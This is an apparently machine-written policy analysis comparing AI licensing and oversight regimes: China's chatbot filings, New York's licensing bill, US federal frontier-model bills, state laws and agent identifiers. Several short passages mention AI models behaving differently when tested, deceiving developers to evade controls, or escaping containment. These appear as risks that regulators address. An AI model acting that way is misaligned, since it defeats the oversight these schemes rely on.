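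A December 2025 draft published by Huanqiu said these assessments should cover users' ages and hours of use, how well the provider spots high-risk users, and when a human takes over. Little of this information exists before launch. Repeating the assessment at 100,000 users is a sensible way to catch harms too rare to appear in a trial, such as a few users becoming dangerously dependent. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a companion chatbot, so there is little experience with these reports yet.

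Agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concluded in October that the Chinese rules did not cover them at all. On 6 November the industry ministry extended the permit that phones already need before they can connect to a network. Phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled agent must now also pass tests of the agent, including an assessment of fraud risks, according to National Business Daily (2026). The agent should have a unique identity code, and the manufacturer must report major changes to the device and have it tested again. Experts must also review plans for online upgrades before the upgrades reach users (Zhou, 2026).

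This is a re-approval duty, which the chatbot filing largely lacks, but it applies only to agents that come with a device. An agent running on a rented server would not go through these tests, although one offered to the public may still need a CAC filing.

### App stores and the 2026 campaign

App stores help enforce the rules. In July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT because they lacked the required permits. Some stores now require a filing number before they list an app, and Huawei's added a dedicated check in 2026. This saves the CAC a lot of searching, because an app that can't get into the main stores will struggle to find users. But websites don't go through app stores, and a store that confirms a filing number is genuine may not know whether the app uses the model it names.

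Enforcement in late 2025 focused on how people used AI. The CAC pursued sellers who impersonated public figures in live broadcasts and services that failed to label generated content, while its Shanghai office ran a special campaign on generative AI companies (Bird & Bird's *China TMT*). The founder of the Alien Chat service faced prosecution over pornographic content the service generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

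Missing filings were one of the main targets of a national campaign that began in April 2026. The CAC's news site (2026) reported in July that officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the campaign's first phase. That was nearly nine times the number of services and applications on record at the end of June. The total included products with other faults, such as missing labels, so we can't tell from it how many had failed to file. Even so, a large part of the market was probably not on the CAC's lists.

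The number of registered applications then grew quickly. The figures below come from the CAC, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and AppInChina:

| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local offices registered 68 applications in May and June, and 224 in September and October. The campaign seems the most likely reason for the increase, though some cities also reward companies for complying. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm. From September, the campaign's second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors (Yang, 2026).

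### What the tests look for

The national standard's list of 31 risks begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, followed soon after by harming the country's image and undermining national unity. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in this first group, twice the minimum for each form of discrimination. Chatbots must not refuse certain questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can pass only if its model gives answers that officials find acceptable, rather than staying silent on politics.

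The list also includes discrimination, invasion of privacy, defamation and danger to people's health, which other governments worry about too. No category specifically covers help with hacking or building weapons, or a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

Parts of the method would work for such risks. A regulator elsewhere could fix the size of a question bank, test for both too many and too few refusals, and repeat the tests itself, as the Chinese offices do. But the pass mark would have to change, because it is an average over all the questions. The standard requires only 20 questions on danger to people's health in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, so a model that failed every one would lose only one percentage point and could still pass easily. One bad answer in ten may be tolerable for rude remarks, but not for instructions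 on making a poison. For severe risks, the regulator would need a separate test with a much stricter limit.

Someone other than the company would also have to write the test questions. A company that writes its own can train the model on them, and its score will then be a poor measure of how the model handles new questions. Keyword lists would be even less useful, since a request for help with an attack can consist entirely of ordinary words.

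Testing a model with single questions misses behaviour that develops over a conversation or a long task. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has built a separate system to review conversations in which the user's intent changes. To test an agent with access to email and a bank account, the regulator would have to watch it carry out whole tasks in a simulated environment, and repeat this after each major update. The CSET translators doubt that China can enforce even the stricter parts of its present standard while its developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

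## Two proposals for licensing high-risk AI in general

Two proposals from 2023 would require official approval before anyone could use a high-risk AI system in most fields. Neither China's chatbot rules nor the EU's AI Act requires a bank to get such approval before it scores borrowers with its own model. One proposal is an article by the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, and the other is a bill in the New York State Assembly. The article is mostly about why a company should have to justify its system, and it leaves the question of how to administer licensing for later. The bill has detailed rules on logs, changes and inspections, but it is vague about who needs a licence.

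### A presumption that high-risk AI is unlawful

Malgieri and Pasquale would presume a high-risk system unlawful until its provider had shown a public authority that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The article doesn't define these terms one by one. Most of the detail comes from the principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The two professors would extend those principles to AI systems the GDPR doesn't cover.

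They distinguish justifying a decision from explaining it. A lender might accurately explain that its model turned someone down because of their postcode. To justify the decision, the lender would have to show that using postcodes was lawful and fair.

Some of the principles would be hard to meet at the same time. An employer choosing the best candidate doesn't need to know anyone's religion, ethnic origin or chances of taking maternity leave, so under the principle of data minimisation it shouldn't collect that information. But a developer with no data on ethnicity will struggle to prove that its program treats ethnic groups equally. The provider should also show that the algorithm wasn't first developed for another purpose. A hiring program built on a general-purpose language model might fail for that reason alone.

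The licence would depend on the use as well as the software. Researchers have found that people who search for information about Parkinson's disease tend to move a computer mouse with tiny tremors that only machine learning can detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would let an authority license health care providers to use this finding for early diagnosis, and refuse a licence to a company that wanted to use it to discriminate against people with the tremors.

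Europe has some experience with this kind of permission. Before the GDPR, Italian law required the data protection authority's approval for processing sensitive data, and French law required it for some uses of genetic and biometric data. The article doesn't examine how many requests those authorities received or refused. Those numbers would have helped show whether a small office can handle such requests.

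Companies would publish the justification or a summary of it, so that a rejected applicant could use it to complain or sue. Publication might also help the regulator, since outsiders were the first to notice the face recognition in Rome's stadium and the stalled cars in San Francisco. A summary would be much less useful to the regulator, because the company could leave out unfavorable test results.

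After approval, the authority could require audits or renewals. Malgieri and Pasquale compare these to eyesight checks for older drivers, and recognise that a company might get a licence by promising to meet standards and later abandon them. But they don't set a renewal period or specify any regular reports. Licence fees would help pay for the regulator, as drug companies' fees help pay for the FDA. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that somebody has to estimate the resources needed for even a first version of the scheme.

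### Would a licence have helped Replika's users?

They argue for acting early partly because banning a harmful app once it has many users hurts those who have come to depend on it, while leaving it running allows the harm to continue. Their main example is Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika's developer from using Italian users' data, as Pollina and Coulter (2023) reported in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

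Users were distressed soon after the ban, but it may not have been the cause. According to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, people complained in the following days that the chatbot no longer responded to their sexual advances. The administrator of a Facebook group then said that Luka, the company behind Replika, had confirmed the end of erotic chat. The users were upset by this change to the product, and the Italian order covered only users in Italy. Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million, so the order may have prompted the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Malgieri and Pasquale say that Italy's ban on ChatGPT also caused distress, but both news stories they cite for this are about Replika.

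Licensing would probably have exposed one of the problems before launch, because an official could have seen that nothing kept children out. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, according to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*.

Emotional dependence is harder to detect in advance because it develops over months of use. If it appeared after the licence was granted, an authority deciding whether to withdraw the licence would face the same dilemma as the Italian regulator. Luka could also have removed the feature for its own reasons, with or without a licence. To protect users from that, the authority would need to set conditions on how companies withdraw features, which the article doesn't propose.

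The professors' plan for a gradual start weakens the argument further. They suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example by requiring proof of fairness and accuracy once a system is used by or affects more than a million people. A companion app could then attract a million users, some of whom would already be attached to it, before it had to prove that it was fair and accurate.

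### Small companies and free speech

Size thresholds are meant to spare small companies the burden of applying for a licence. The EU already uses them in its law on online platforms, which reserves some duties for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Malgieri and Pasquale prefer lighter duties for small companies to an exemption, because a start-up can also do serious damage, for instance by selling software that scores students. They don't list the lighter duties, and in their conclusion they say the requirements might reach smaller companies "only gradually (if at all)", which sounds like an exemption after all.

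In the United States, a company might argue that its model's output is speech and that the government can't require permission for it. Malgieri and Pasquale compare their licence to a parade permit, which regulates when and where people march but not what they march for. They also cite a 2021 ruling in a case against the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The court reviewed Illinois's biometric privacy law under *intermediate scrutiny*, a less demanding test than the one for laws that target particular messages, because the law didn't favour any viewpoint. American law has also long restricted what goes into a credit score.

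These comparisons are fairly convincing for a program that scores borrowers or job applicants. They are weaker for a chatbot, because an official has to judge the content of its answers to decide whether it is manipulative. China's tests show how easily such judgments can become a check on political opinions.

### Who would need a licence in New York

In October 2023, New York State Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced bill A8195, the *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act*. It would make New York's secretary of state responsible for licensing. A system would count as high-risk if it could significantly harm people's liberty, finances, privacy, bodies or emotions, or if it had significant implications for government, infrastructure or the environment.

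Ten kinds of system would always count as high-risk. The list includes autonomous weapons and systems for medical diagnosis, driving, credit scoring, share trading and surveillance, but not systems for hiring or education. Any system that assists decisions in a government agency would also count, so a program that helps a parks department plan its mowing might need a license.

The bill forbids anyone to "operate" a high-risk system in the state without a licence. It doesn't define "operate", but it defines an "operator" as the person who distributes the system and controls its development. This suggests that the developer needs the licence, rather than the hospital or bank that uses the system. If the code is publicly accessible, the operator is the platform that hosts it, so a website with thousands of open models might be responsible for systems it had no part in building. A developer would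 also need the secretary's written permission before releasing high-risk source code so widely that nobody could control its use. Deliberately releasing it without permission would be a felony.

The application would give the secretary little information about the system. It must contain details of the company and its officers, and describe every known type of use. It need not include test results, though the secretary designs the form and could ask for them. After reviewing the application, the secretary could refuse a licence because of the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness", a standard that is not specific to AI.

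### What the secretary would see

After approval, the licence holder would have to set up an ethics board of at least five people from outside its management. Each year the board would report on all the system's possible uses, "whether likely or unlikely", assess the risks of each, and review the past year's failures. A general-purpose chatbot has too many possible uses to list them all, and the serious risks could be hard to find in such a long list. The licence holder would also file its own annual report, under penalty of perjury.

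The system would have to create a log every time it ran, and the company would keep the logs for ten years, much longer than the EU's six months. The company would also keep a backup of every version, so an investigator could run the version that made a disputed decision. The secretary could demand the logs, the source code and the company's other records, and question people under oath. The company would pay for the examination. The findings would normally stay confidential, whereas Malgieri and Pasquale want the public to see the justification.

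The secretary would also periodically review each system's source code and "outcomes", and could make binding recommendations. But the code of a machine-learning system reveals fairly little about its behaviour, which depends mostly on the parameters it learned in training. The bill never mentions parameters or training data. The secretary could still learn a lot from outcomes and old versions, if the office had staff who could test them.

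The same focus on source code affects the rules on changes:

| Change | Definition | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Minor improvements, error corrections, or any other change meant to improve function, security or performance | Not required |
| Modification | New code that alters how the system makes decisions | Within 30 business days, with one extension of up to 30 more |
| Upgrade | New code that adds features or functions | The same |
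| Rewrite | New code that effectively creates a new version, or undoes much of the secretary's original findings | Within 180 business days, with an extension of up to 180 days |

If a company retrained its model on new data without editing the code, it could argue that it hadn't made a modification. Even when it did edit the code, it could often choose how to classify the change. For example, correcting a fault in how a program ranks people is an error correction, but it also alters how the program makes decisions. Another clause extends the duty to disclose a system to "any updates", so the secretary might hear about such a change without having a say in it. If the secretary didn't answer a request for a modification or upgrade in time, the change would be approved automatically, so an overloaded office would end up approving changes that nobody had read.

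A company would have to report a malfunction that harmed or could have harmed someone. The bill sets no deadline for the report, and the duty applies only when the system "fails to operate as intended". A company might therefore never have to report a system that discriminated while working as designed.

### Fees, penalties and the bill's fate

Fees would depend on the cost of enforcement, the size of the business and the risk from its system. Together, they would have to cover the full cost of running the scheme. The bill contains no fee amounts and no estimate of how many companies would apply.

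The general civil penalty could not exceed the company's gain from the violation or the damage it caused, whichever is greater. A company that failed to keep its logs might have gained almost nothing and caused no provable damage, so the cap could be close to zero. Knowingly lying in an application would carry a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both. Losing the licence would be the stronger sanction. The secretary could suspend it for up to 30 days without a hearing if there was a substantial risk of public harm, and could revoke it if the company didn't file its reports.

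The bill never left the Assembly's science and technology committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023). The New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary* lists no matching bill in the Senate. Vanel and others introduced a successor, A3356, in January 2025. Its text, the New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), is much the same as the earlier bill's, with new section numbers. A3356 was still in committee in January 2026, according to Legilist's *A 3356*, and the legislature has since ended its session. New York passed another AI law in 2025, the RAISE Act, but it relies on reports from the developers of frontier models and doesn't require a licence.

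### A hiring program under both proposals

Suppose a logistics company in Buffalo has 600 employees and receives 12,000 job applications a year. It buys applicant-ranking software from a Texas developer that sells the same software to 300 employers of similar size.

Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, the program would be high-risk because they adopt the EU's list, which includes employment. The developer would probably apply for the license, as the "provider". But their conclusion puts the burden of proof on "developers, vendors, and users", which could include the logistics company. If the authority began with systems that affect more than a million people, it would have to decide whether to count the 12,000 people the program ranks each year in Buffalo or the 3.6 million it ranks across all 300 employers.

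The developer would file a statement arguing that the program is accurate and fair, that it uses only relevant data, and that applicants can contest a decision. A year later, the authority would still have that statement, and the public might have a summary. Any newer information would depend on audits and renewals, which the article leaves to the legislature. Malgieri and Pasquale also allow for lawmakers to exempt systems already in use, and the authority might have no statement for those.

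Under the New York State Assembly bill, the program might not need a licence, because hiring isn't on the bill's list. The secretary could still decide that losing a job opportunity significantly harms someone's finances. A program that inferred applicants' personalities from video interviews would be easier to classify, because the list includes psychological profiling to predict behaviour.

The program might even be illegal. The bill bans systems that predict a person's behaviour and lead to a reaction that harms the person's financial interests "without legal justification". A program that predicts who will perform badly and rejects them comes close to that description. Whether the bill bans the program would depend on what counts as a legal justification, which the bill doesn't define. The secretary couldn't license a banned system for a private employer to run on its own, and knowingly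 operating one would be a felony.

If the program did need a licence, the Texas developer would be the natural applicant, since it distributes the program and controls its development. The logistics company would operate the program only in the everyday sense of the word. But if it customised the software, it might count as having developed the program "in part" and would then have to register too. Any other software connected to the program, such as the company's personnel database, might need a separate certificate of cybersecurity.

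The developer would file its officers' names and addresses, the members of its ethics board and a description of the program's uses. A year later, the secretary would have the two annual reports and any malfunction reports. The developer would hold a log of every ranking, including those from Buffalo. If an equality body became suspicious in August about a woman's rejection in January, the secretary could still obtain the log and the version of the program that ranked her. However, the log might not record the other applicants' sex or ethnicity, and without that information the secretary couldn't tell whether the program had treated women worse.

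The secretary also might not know that the logistics company uses the program. Applicants would have to list types of use but not customers, and the public directory would list only licence holders. The bill doesn't require a customer list in the annual report, though the secretary could.

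## US proposals to license the release of the most capable models

The main federal proposals would cover frontier models whatever their use, whereas New York's bill would classify AI systems mainly by use. Some of the federal proposals would make it unlawful to release or even develop a frontier model without the government's approval. None of these proposals is law. As of December 2026, the federal government reviews new models under a formally voluntary arrangement, while three states rely on companies' published safety plans and incident reports.

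### From Senate testimony to approval gates

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a similar framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license advanced general-purpose models and models for risky uses such as face recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents.

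Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller argument that year in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They compared a deployment licence to drug approval. The developer would get and keep the licence by showing that the model met safety standards. A regulator that can only punish violations may act after a dangerous model is already in wide use.

Anderljung and colleagues thought a deployment licence might come too late. Before release, somebody could steal or leak the model, and developers test models on a small scale and use them internally. A company might also never release its best model, selling only what it produces. The researchers therefore suggested licensing development as well, which would let the regulator know about upcoming models. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose a burden out of proportion to the danger, and proposed reserving licences for the riskiest activities.

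Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure for only the largest AI projects. Developers need the regulator's approval at two main points. The first is before they start a large training run, so the regulator knows about the model before it exists. The second is before they deploy the finished model, and the regulator bases this decision on experiments meant to demonstrate that the model is safe. Monitoring continues after deployment.

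Salvador acknowledges that it would be hard to define when a model is ready for deployment and to run experiments that regulators can trust. The regulator would also have to stop developers from skipping the second gate, exclude safe models from the process early, and limit its own paperwork. Defining readiness may be the hardest of these tasks. Tutt could propose a maximum rate of fatal accidents for a self-driving car, but a general-purpose model performs thousands of different tasks, and no single rate covers them.

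Political opinion then turned against licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's call for licences with a later period when the federal government opposed state regulation of frontier AI and a consensus began to form around published safety frameworks.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and could demand their code and *weights*, the parameters a model learns in training. Developers that deployed a model without taking part in the programme would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill set no pass mark, so officials could have learned a great deal about a dangerous model without being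 able to refuse its release.

### The White House's voluntary reviews

The White House has moved back towards oversight since April 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump issued an executive order in June on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order also sought to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. But Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* noted that the office had no funding unless Congress provided it.

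In practice, the reviews seem to have become more than an offer of help. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. Under China's chatbot filing system, officials similarly test and hold back models under rules that formally require less. No federal statute specifies what an American developer must submit, how long a review may take or how the developer can appeal.

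Developers can choose whether to take part, though refusing could have consequences. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes Anthropic, a leading developer, as the target of a "capricious executive branch". The administration also sets deadlines. In early December, its SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

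The government sees what companies agree to show it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but thought these would go only as far as the companies allowed.

Two other proposals, neither of which would require a licence, suggest what information the government may lack. The same group wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. One of the bill's sponsors said in a release from the Office of Rep. Whitesides that it would give the government's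 standards agency "the visibility it needs".

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the act would not override stronger state laws.

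Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, so the regulator would have evidence from somebody other than the applicant. This improves on the New York bill, which doesn't require applications to include test results. But officials who rely on a verifier's findings may miss a danger that the verifier didn't test for. In an essay published that September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Schiff wanted a law requiring every company to have them.

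The value of pre-release approval depends partly on what happens when the regulator is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. CAISI would have no power to block a model, and developers could release one if testing ran past a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

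Suppose a regulator has three teams, and each takes a month to test a model. Together they can test 36 models a year. If developers submit 50 and may release any model still untested at the deadline, they will release 14 without a test. If release requires approval, those 14 will wait, and by the end of the year the queue will be almost five months long. Developers would then press for more staff or shorter tests. Using outside verifiers, as the MONITOR Act does, should shorten the queue, but the regulator still has to read their reports and decide.

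Withdrawing approval after release works when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can switch it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the decision before release is close to the only one that matters. A regulator therefore has good reason to demand more evidence before approving an open-weight model.

### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

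The FRONTIER Act, which would license auditors instead of the models, began as a compromise between Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee.

Under the July version, every frontier developer would publish a report when it deployed a new or substantially modified model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the report would cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Developers would report critical safety incidents to an under secretary of commerce, and large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including those used internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

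*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "a visibility bill at heart". The government would learn about a model without having to approve it, though the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment. Another post there, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, describes how much work the under secretary's office would have. It would have to license auditors, review incident reports, keep the coverage thresholds up to date and define a "substantial modification". A loose definition would let a developer improve a model repeatedly without publishing a new report.

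The definition of an incident matters just as much. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft that preceded the bill would have included events that had not yet harmed anyone, whereas California and New York require actual harm for some kinds of incident. But unlike the state laws, the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The Institute for Security and Technology cites as a precedent Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents it covered.

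Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version still relies on independent verifiers and would let the government block a dangerous model, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. The verifiers may therefore have to judge a company largely against its own promises, and a company that promised little could pass easily.

### Government testers in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would give officials much closer contact with the models. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three Commerce Department proposals with formal backing from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican.

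Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they were deployed, even to the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals, although only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme.

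That judgement seems right for monitoring. A licensing authority sees a model when the developer applies, and the developer decides which version to submit and when. An evaluator inside the company could follow the model during development and ask about a test result that never reached the final report. That advantage would shrink if evaluators stayed at one company long enough to adopt its view of the risks.

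### Who has to prove that a model is dangerous

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

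Under a licence, gaps in the evidence count against the developer, whereas under Anthropic's draft they would count against the government, which knows less about the model. Suppose a developer's tests give ambiguous evidence that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. A licensing authority could ask for a better experiment and wait for the results. The Commerce Department would have to argue in court from the ambiguous evidence, and the developer could presumably release the model unless the court stopped it.

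One argument for involving a court is that an administration could block a company's models because it disliked the company. Hashim thinks Anthropic drafted the bill to protect itself from the executive branch. But a licensing law can guard against such abuse by letting developers appeal to a court if they are refused a license.

The draft's evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim still thinks the draft has good provisions on security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the section on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

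The Ban Superintelligence Act is the most restrictive proposal. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Its main backers are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

Companies would need the department's permit to work on "advanced" AI, a term the department could redefine as the technology improved. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. This access to infrastructure would give the department more information than any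 other scheme here, if it had people who could interpret it. Because the permit covers development, it would also address Anderljung and colleagues' worry that a model could do harm before release.

| Proposal | Approval needed in advance | Who examines the model | How the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes, for release | Independent verifiers | Refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | Independent verifiers | Block a dangerous model |
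| SAFE AI Act draft | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Block the model's release |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Evaluators that certify themselves | Win a federal court order |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Yes, for development | The new department, with full access | Refuse a permit |

### What California, New York and Illinois chose

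The three states with laws on frontier models don't license them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessment of each new model when they release it. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

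California's DMV can keep a driverless car off the road until it approves the company's application, but no state official has to approve a frontier model before release. The state learns about the model's dangers from the developer's account, at about the same time as the public. An official who finds that account alarming has no license application to deny. The advantage is that developers don't have to wait for approval, and the state doesn't need a team that can test the world's most capable models.

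Published frameworks also let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, though it is less certain that outsiders can see what it did. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate argued that neither lawmakers nor the public had any "meaningful insight" into whether companies kept their commitments.

Federal lawmakers' June draft would have overridden these state laws for three years, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three regulatory functions. None of the three bills now before Congress for a Commerce Department regulator would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would have combined a federal power to block unsafe models with limits on the states.

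### Regulatory capture, secrecy and delay

Since Altman's testimony, critics have accused the largest AI companies of wanting regulation for their own benefit. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. A licence requirement could help established companies because they can spread the cost of an application over far more customers than a new rival can.

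Supporters can reply that a scheme needn't cover small companies. Salvador's scheme covers only the largest projects, and the June federal draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. But a revenue threshold could miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model before it has sold anything. A threshold based on capability would cover that laboratory, but it would also impose the application costs that critics worry about.

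Anthropic's draft only partly supports the charge of regulatory capture. It shows a leading developer trying to shape the law in its own interest, but by weakening the government's powers. A company that mainly wanted a licence to keep out competitors would be unlikely to make it so hard for the government to block models. The more immediate danger seems to be that companies will write standards they can easily meet. To prevent this, the advocacy groups want the government to set the standards.

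Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice said that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version of the act would let companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their public reports, but that wouldn't protect what they gave to auditors and officials. If a regulator kept copies of model weights, they could be stolen from it as well as from the developer, so it might do better to run its tests on the developer's computers.

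All of these plans face delays. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, senators in mid-September did not expect any of the AI bills then under discussion to advance. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may improve the chances of a licensing law, but bills that haven't passed by then will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until July 2028 even if the new Congress passed the act in its first week.

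## What licence conditions can require, and what they reveal

The five regimes and two sets of proposals differ in who holds the licence, what information the regulator receives without asking, and what happens when a system changes. The last two rows cover bills that are not law.

| Case | Holder | What triggers the duty | Data sent unasked | Data available on request | Rule for updates | Sanction |
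|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California driverless cars | Company running the cars | Use on public roads | Crashes, mileage, stoppages, police notices | Details of an incident, evidence for the safety case | Approval for new areas, hours, vehicle models or much higher speeds | Limits on the fleet, suspension, revocation |
| Indian trading algorithms | Broker | Offering an algorithm to ordinary investors, or trading fast | An identifier on every order | Broker's records, through inspection | Approval for every change | Blocking one algorithm, fines |
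| US medical devices | Manufacturer | Sale | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | Test records for updates | New clearance for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them | Recall |
| EU AI Act | Police for live face recognition; developers register most other systems | Each search; sale or first use | Notices of searches, database entries, serious incidents | Technical files, logs, monitoring data | New self-assessment after a substantial change | Ending the search; fines, removal from the market |
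| Chinese chatbots | Company offering the service | Offering it to the public | Filing and changes to it | Logs, through inspection | In-house assessment after an important update | Taking the service offline |
| New York bill | Usually the developer | "Operating" a high-risk system | Annual reports, malfunctions | Logs, source code, old versions | Approval for changes to decisions or features | Suspension, revocation, penalties |
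| Federal frontier bills | Developer | Release or development, depending on the bill | Model reports and incidents (FRONTIER Act) | Full access to infrastructure (Ban Superintelligence Act) | New report after a substantial modification (FRONTIER Act) | Refusing or blocking a model, fines |

Licence holders themselves produce most of the information that regulators receive without asking for it. The main exception is India, where the exchange itself records each order. Licence holders mostly report counts and events, and hand over the evidence that would explain them only when an official asks. The official therefore has to suspect something first, as the DMV did before it got the rest of Cruise's video.

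California gets the fullest data partly because the same company usually builds and operates the cars, whereas the maker of a medical device usually doesn't know what happened to a hospital's patients.

### Identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip through several companies' websites. Each company may see only part of what the agent does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures that a licence could require: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It calls for more research before any of these become compulsory, and it mostly considers agents that a company hosts and offers as a service.

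An *agent identifier* is a label on an agent's output, such as a watermark on an image or a line of text in a request to a bank's computer. It may show only that some agent was involved, or it may identify a particular one, as India's codes do for trading algorithms. It can also link to an *agent card*, which lists details such as the agent's developer, its user, the tools it can use and test results for the underlying model.

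The hosting company attaches the identifier and holds the card, while the bank or shop dealing with the agent sees the identifier. If several people reported scam payments with the same identifier, a regulator could look up the card and ask the host to shut the agent down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running copy. A company might run a thousand copies of one agent, and perhaps only one received a bad instruction.

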